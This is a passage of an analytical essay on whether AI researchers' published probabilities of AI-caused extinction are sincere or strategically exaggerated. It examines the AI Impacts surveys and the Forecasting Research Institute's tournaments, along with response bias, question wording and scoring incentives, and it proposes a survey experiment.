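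Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development on its own if its safety measures were inadequate, but it removed that commitment in February 2026. In November Amodei said the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). The delay was presumably expensive, but Anthropic chose its timing and length. When leaders can rewrite or ignore a trigger for pausing, their evaluators' reports become advice, and an evaluator who wants a delay has to persuade the leaders instead of just reporting that a danger can't be excluded.

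Amodei has also proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and letting the government block dangerous models. This would take the judgment away from the people who profit from the product. A hostile Hot Air columnist objects that many likely evaluators have financial or personal ties to Anthropic, and treats those ties as proof of a scheme. Still, who appoints the evaluators is a fair question. In figure skating, national federations tended to choose the judges who had shown the most bias in the past, and a company or a rival's ally in government could likewise choose biased AI evaluators.

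## Surveys and tournaments: what AI experts' stated probabilities reveal

To tell sincere estimates of AI risk from strategic ones, an observer has to compare answers that people gave under different conditions. Five comparisons could help, though sincere people can also produce each of the patterns that would suggest strategic answers.

| Comparison | Pattern if people overstate on purpose | How sincere people could produce it |
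|---|---|---|
| Anonymous and public answers | Public figures are higher | Journalists quote the most worried |
| Answers with and without pay for accuracy | Unpaid figures are higher | People think harder when money depends on it |
| People with and without a financial stake | Those who profit from alarm give higher figures | People choose employers who share their views |
| One person before and after acquiring a stake | The figure rises once alarm is profitable | New evidence arrives in the meantime |
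| Records on near-term questions | Alarming forecasts fail more often | Honest people can be overconfident |

Most of the data come from AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and a standing panel of experts. Neither organization designed its studies to detect strategic exaggeration.

### The 2024 survey of AI researchers

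In December 2024 AI Impacts e-mailed researchers at 19,874 addresses who had published at one of five leading AI conferences or in one journal the year before. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The results appeared only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), but the answers predate that summer's AI security incidents.

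The main question was how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean answer was 18.3 per cent and the median 10. Other respondents received a version limited to the next hundred years, or one about people failing to control advanced AI. The mean of all 1,489 answers to the three versions was 18.2 per cent. About 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles as 1, 10 and 25 per cent, with answers as high as 100.

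The most worried quarter of respondents supplied at least half of the 18.2 per cent mean. Even if everyone in the other three quarters had answered at the top of their quarter, they would have contributed only (1 + 10 + 25) / 4 = 9 points. The most worried quarter's own average was between 37 and 62 per cent.

A few exaggerators could not have produced this mean. Changing one answer from 10 to 100 raises the mean by 0.06 points. If the honest mean had been 10, about 136 respondents, or one in eleven, would have had to make that change to raise it to 18.2. Each respondent had almost no influence on the result and therefore had little reason to misreport, although some participants in the Karlsruhe laboratory exaggerated for about one extra cent.

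Suppose a regulator picked a small panel of five of these respondents at random and acted on the highest answer. Even if all 1,489 had answered honestly, there would be a 78 per cent chance that this answer was 25 per cent or higher. The chance that the panel's median was that high would be only 11 per cent. When opinions differ this much, a worst-case rule will usually produce an alarming figure even if nobody exaggerates.

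The median doubled from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent, while the mean rose by only about two points from 16.2. The doubling probably overstates the change, because people like round numbers and just over half of the answers were 10 or higher. If 2 per cent of respondents had answered 5 instead of 10, the median would have fallen below 10. When AI Impacts asked about "extremely bad" outcomes in 2022, the median was 5 and the mean 14, but nearly half the researchers already gave 10 per cent or more, according to its *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*

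### Who replied

Nine out of ten invited researchers did not take part. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), which presents the 2023 results, suspected that people unconcerned about AI had been less likely to open that survey. If researchers who would answer 10 per cent or more were twice as likely to reply in 2024 as the others, their share of the whole field would be 34 per cent instead of 51. If they were three times as likely, it would be 26 per cent.

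AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which mostly concerns the 2023 survey, gives several reasons to doubt that selection was this strong. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. The best check is that the median was also 5 per cent among people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey to promote a view of it.

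Some respondents may also answer to show which camp they belong to, giving a high figure to show that they take the issue seriously or a zero to show that they think it is nonsense. Someone who can hardly remember thinking about the issue has no camp to support, so the agreement between the two medians suggests that neither campaigning nor loyalty to a camp explains the typical answer. It doesn't rule out exaggeration in the highest answers, because a median is unaffected by how high they go. Nor does it rule out that people with no settled view write 5 per cent when they mean only "unlikely".

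Critics have accused the survey itself of exaggeration. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses it together with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement increasingly concerned with AI as a threat to humanity. AI Impacts says it has little reason to please its funders because money for such work has been easy to find. It also notes that it spent much of the money paying respondents about $50 each, to attract people who would otherwise ignore the invitation. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of bad faith, but an organization can still choose its questions badly.

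### What the question asked

Small changes of wording can matter as much as deliberate exaggeration would. In 2022 the median estimate was 5 per cent for AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment, but 10 per cent for "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome, as worded in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two versions, and the more specific story may have been easier to imagine.

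The discrepancy is even larger in the 2024 answers about timing. The researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the equivalent date for when every occupation could be automated was 2098. It is hard to see who would gain from giving answers 56 years apart to two such similar questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats such framing effects as a well-documented weakness of expert surveys, as well as the possible over-representation of researchers who are optimistic about their field.

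Definitions of catastrophe differ as well. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years under business as usual. But the study's examples of a catastrophe included a financial loss of more than 100 billion dollars, which is far less severe than human extinction. Quoting the two results side by side as "experts see a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe" would exaggerate the danger even though every expert had been honest.

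The choice of respondents can make an even bigger difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event on the subject gave an average estimate of 50.5 per cent before it began, compared with 16.2 per cent among the researchers in 2023. The Harvard organizers asked two years later and added the condition that AI development would go on "unimpeded", but most of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

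### The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament

In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 subject experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, first within their own group and later in mixed teams. Because the organizers could not wait until 2100 to reward participants, they scored near-term questions, used reciprocal scoring for distant ones, and gave prizes for good explanations.

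The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the experts' median was 12 per cent and the superforecasters' was about 2 per cent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the groups. The estimates are now dated, since the participants gave them before most people had used a chatbot.

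The institute tried to find out why the two sides disagreed. In 2023 it brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and argument. Afterwards, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. The participants looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds. The answer to the best of these would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap.

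The two groups' estimates were much closer for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, at 40 per cent for the worried group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. A sceptic who wanted to protect the AI industry would be unlikely to give a figure as high as 30 per cent. The answers look more like sincere disagreement about how fast the world can change. But the institute chose participants for their opposed views, so the study can't show how common either view is.

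Its newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveys the same experts repeatedly. In one 2025 survey, a quarter of them gave AI at least an 81 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30 per cent or less. Experts have little political reason to distort their answers to a question about mathematics. If they differ this much on that question, they could easily differ as much, and as sincerely, about the chance of a disaster.

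In the spring of 2026 the institute asked about an AI catastrophe that would kill at least 10 per cent of the world's people. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article sums up the state of knowledge as probably not, though with worryingly high odds. In the same period the institute asked when AI would outperform the great majority of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Their near agreement on timing is striking because the two groups were far apart on extinction in 2022.

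### Anonymous answers and public statements

The ideal test would compare researchers' anonymous estimates with what the same researchers say in public, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The public figures are at least consistent with the anonymous ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) repeats Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent, and the anonymous median was 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, who no longer works for an AI company, told the BBC that 10 per cent "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

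These estimates are not closely comparable, because Hubinger and Hinton meant the death of all humans within ten years. The main version of the question put to the anonymous researchers set no deadline and also covered permanent loss of human power. Many of those who answered 10 per cent would presumably have given a lower figure for extinction alone within a decade.

Two pieces of indirect evidence suggest that people understate the risk in public. Jacob Coxon claims that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. In *existential risk from ai survey results*, the overall estimate from 44 people was about the fourth highest of some fifteen then available. A commenter, surprised by this, suggested among other explanations that publicity might favour lower estimates. Neither piece of evidence is strong, since Coxon was explaining his resignation and the commenter also considered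 chance. But there is no comparable evidence that experts give higher figures in public than anonymously.

### Paying for accuracy

AI Impacts pays survey respondents for taking part, regardless of their answers. The tournament's forecasters could earn money for accuracy, and they gave lower probabilities than the survey respondents. Strategic exaggeration would produce this pattern. But the tournament question covered only extinction by 2100, not disempowerment, and the superforecasters were not AI researchers. Nobody has asked comparable groups the same question with and without payment for accuracy.

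Ordinary payments for accuracy could not settle the matter for extinction in any case. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is b, reports r, and will collect the quadratic score if humanity survives. If humanity dies out, there is nobody to pay or be paid. The expected payment is

(1 − b) × (1 − r²)

which is highest at r = 0 whatever b is. A forecaster interested only in the money should report that extinction is impossible. Reciprocal scoring avoids this problem, but what it measures is partly a belief about what other people will report.

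### People with a stake, and people who gave one up

If AI companies' employees exaggerate for profit, their estimates should be higher than those of academics. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts found a median of at least 5 per cent in both industry and academia. Concern is therefore not limited to industry, but one group's median could still be considerably higher than the other's. The industry group also includes many firms that would gain nothing from alarm, and few researchers from the leading AI companies. Portfolio notes that these companies publish less than they used to at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

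Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from leading laboratories and universities. Twenty of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the laboratory staff that it would lead to explosive growth. The prospect of explosive growth is frightening, but it also makes an AI company look valuable, so a financial motive could explain the difference. Laboratory staff may also have seen results that academics haven't, or joined because they already expected rapid progress.

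This kind of self-selection can raise a group's average considerably without any dishonesty. Suppose researchers hold honest estimates of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 per cent in equal numbers, and their chance of joining a safety team is proportional to their estimate. The team's average is then 10.6 per cent, compared with 6.8 per cent among all researchers.

Interviews with insiders suffer from the same problem. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research filmed with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, 12 of which had been released at the time. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at two of the companies, put the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent. Neel Nanda of DeepMind said at least 10 per cent and called that absurdly high. Palisade admits that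 it approached people through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree, and that safety staff are over-represented. Mary Phuong, also of DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

People who leave AI companies reveal more about their own sincerity. Alexander mentions Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 and later gave a 50 per cent chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level. That estimate is high, though it isn't directly comparable with the survey answers because it is conditional on AI reaching that level. Many people who leave do so because of their beliefs, so they can't stand in for a group without a stake.

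Following one person over time would remove much of this difficulty. Dario Amodei's recorded worries from 2013 and 2017 suggest that his concern did not begin with Anthropic. Alexander also quotes the *New Yorker*'s account that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly responded to the 2017 proposal for a coalition of laboratories by repeatedly asking how the company could raise more money. He evidently did not regard safety warnings as a way to raise it. But there is no early probability from Amodei to compare with a later one.

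AI Impacts may be able to do better. It writes to researchers individually and has kept its questions nearly the same since 2016. Some people may have answered in more than one year and moved to an AI company in between. Linking their answers, with their consent, would show whether their estimates changed more than those of colleagues who stayed at universities.

### Forecasts that events have already tested

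An expert who wants to alarm the public has a reason to overstate the speed of progress as well as the danger. Some of the tournament's questions covered the years to 2025, so the institute could later check those forecasts. Participants had generally underestimated progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

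The AI experts were thus less wrong than the superforecasters about AI, but the two groups did about equally well across all the near-term questions, which also covered other subjects. More accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried about human extinction. In 2026 the institute still thought that the median expert on its newer panel was substantially underestimating progress. AI Impacts' respondents have come to expect faster progress, moving their date for machines that outperform people at every task from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the 2024 survey.

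This evidence counts against the idea that experts as a group exaggerate what AI can do. It is weaker evidence on whether they exaggerate the risk of extinction. Someone exaggerating strategically would forecast honestly about events that will soon test their predictions, and exaggerate only in forecasts for 2100. Someone who correctly predicts that AI will soon win medals in mathematics could also be mistaken in predicting that it will kill people.

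### Telling respondents how a decision will use their answers

AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute do not appear to have told respondents that their answers would be used to make a decision, or what rule would be used to make it. Some respondents may have had an audience in mind, since AI Impacts' first survey was among the most discussed scientific papers of 2017. But without a known rule, respondents can't work out which answer would serve their aims, and researchers can't learn from the answers whether a worst-case rule encourages exaggeration.

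AI Impacts already assigns different versions of its questions at random, so it could test this directly. A third of the respondents would receive the usual question. The organizers would tell the rest that they each belong to a panel of five. They would tell half of this group that a regulator will see their panel's median answer, and the other half that the regulator will see only the highest. The panels need to be small because in a survey of 1,489 people, somebody has already answered 100 per cent, and no exaggeration can raise the highest answer further.

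With about 500 people in each group, the experiment would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 26 to 34 per cent in the share who answer 25 or more. Respondents would have to believe the regulator was real, because if they thought the exercise was hypothetical, they would have no more reason to misreport than they do now.
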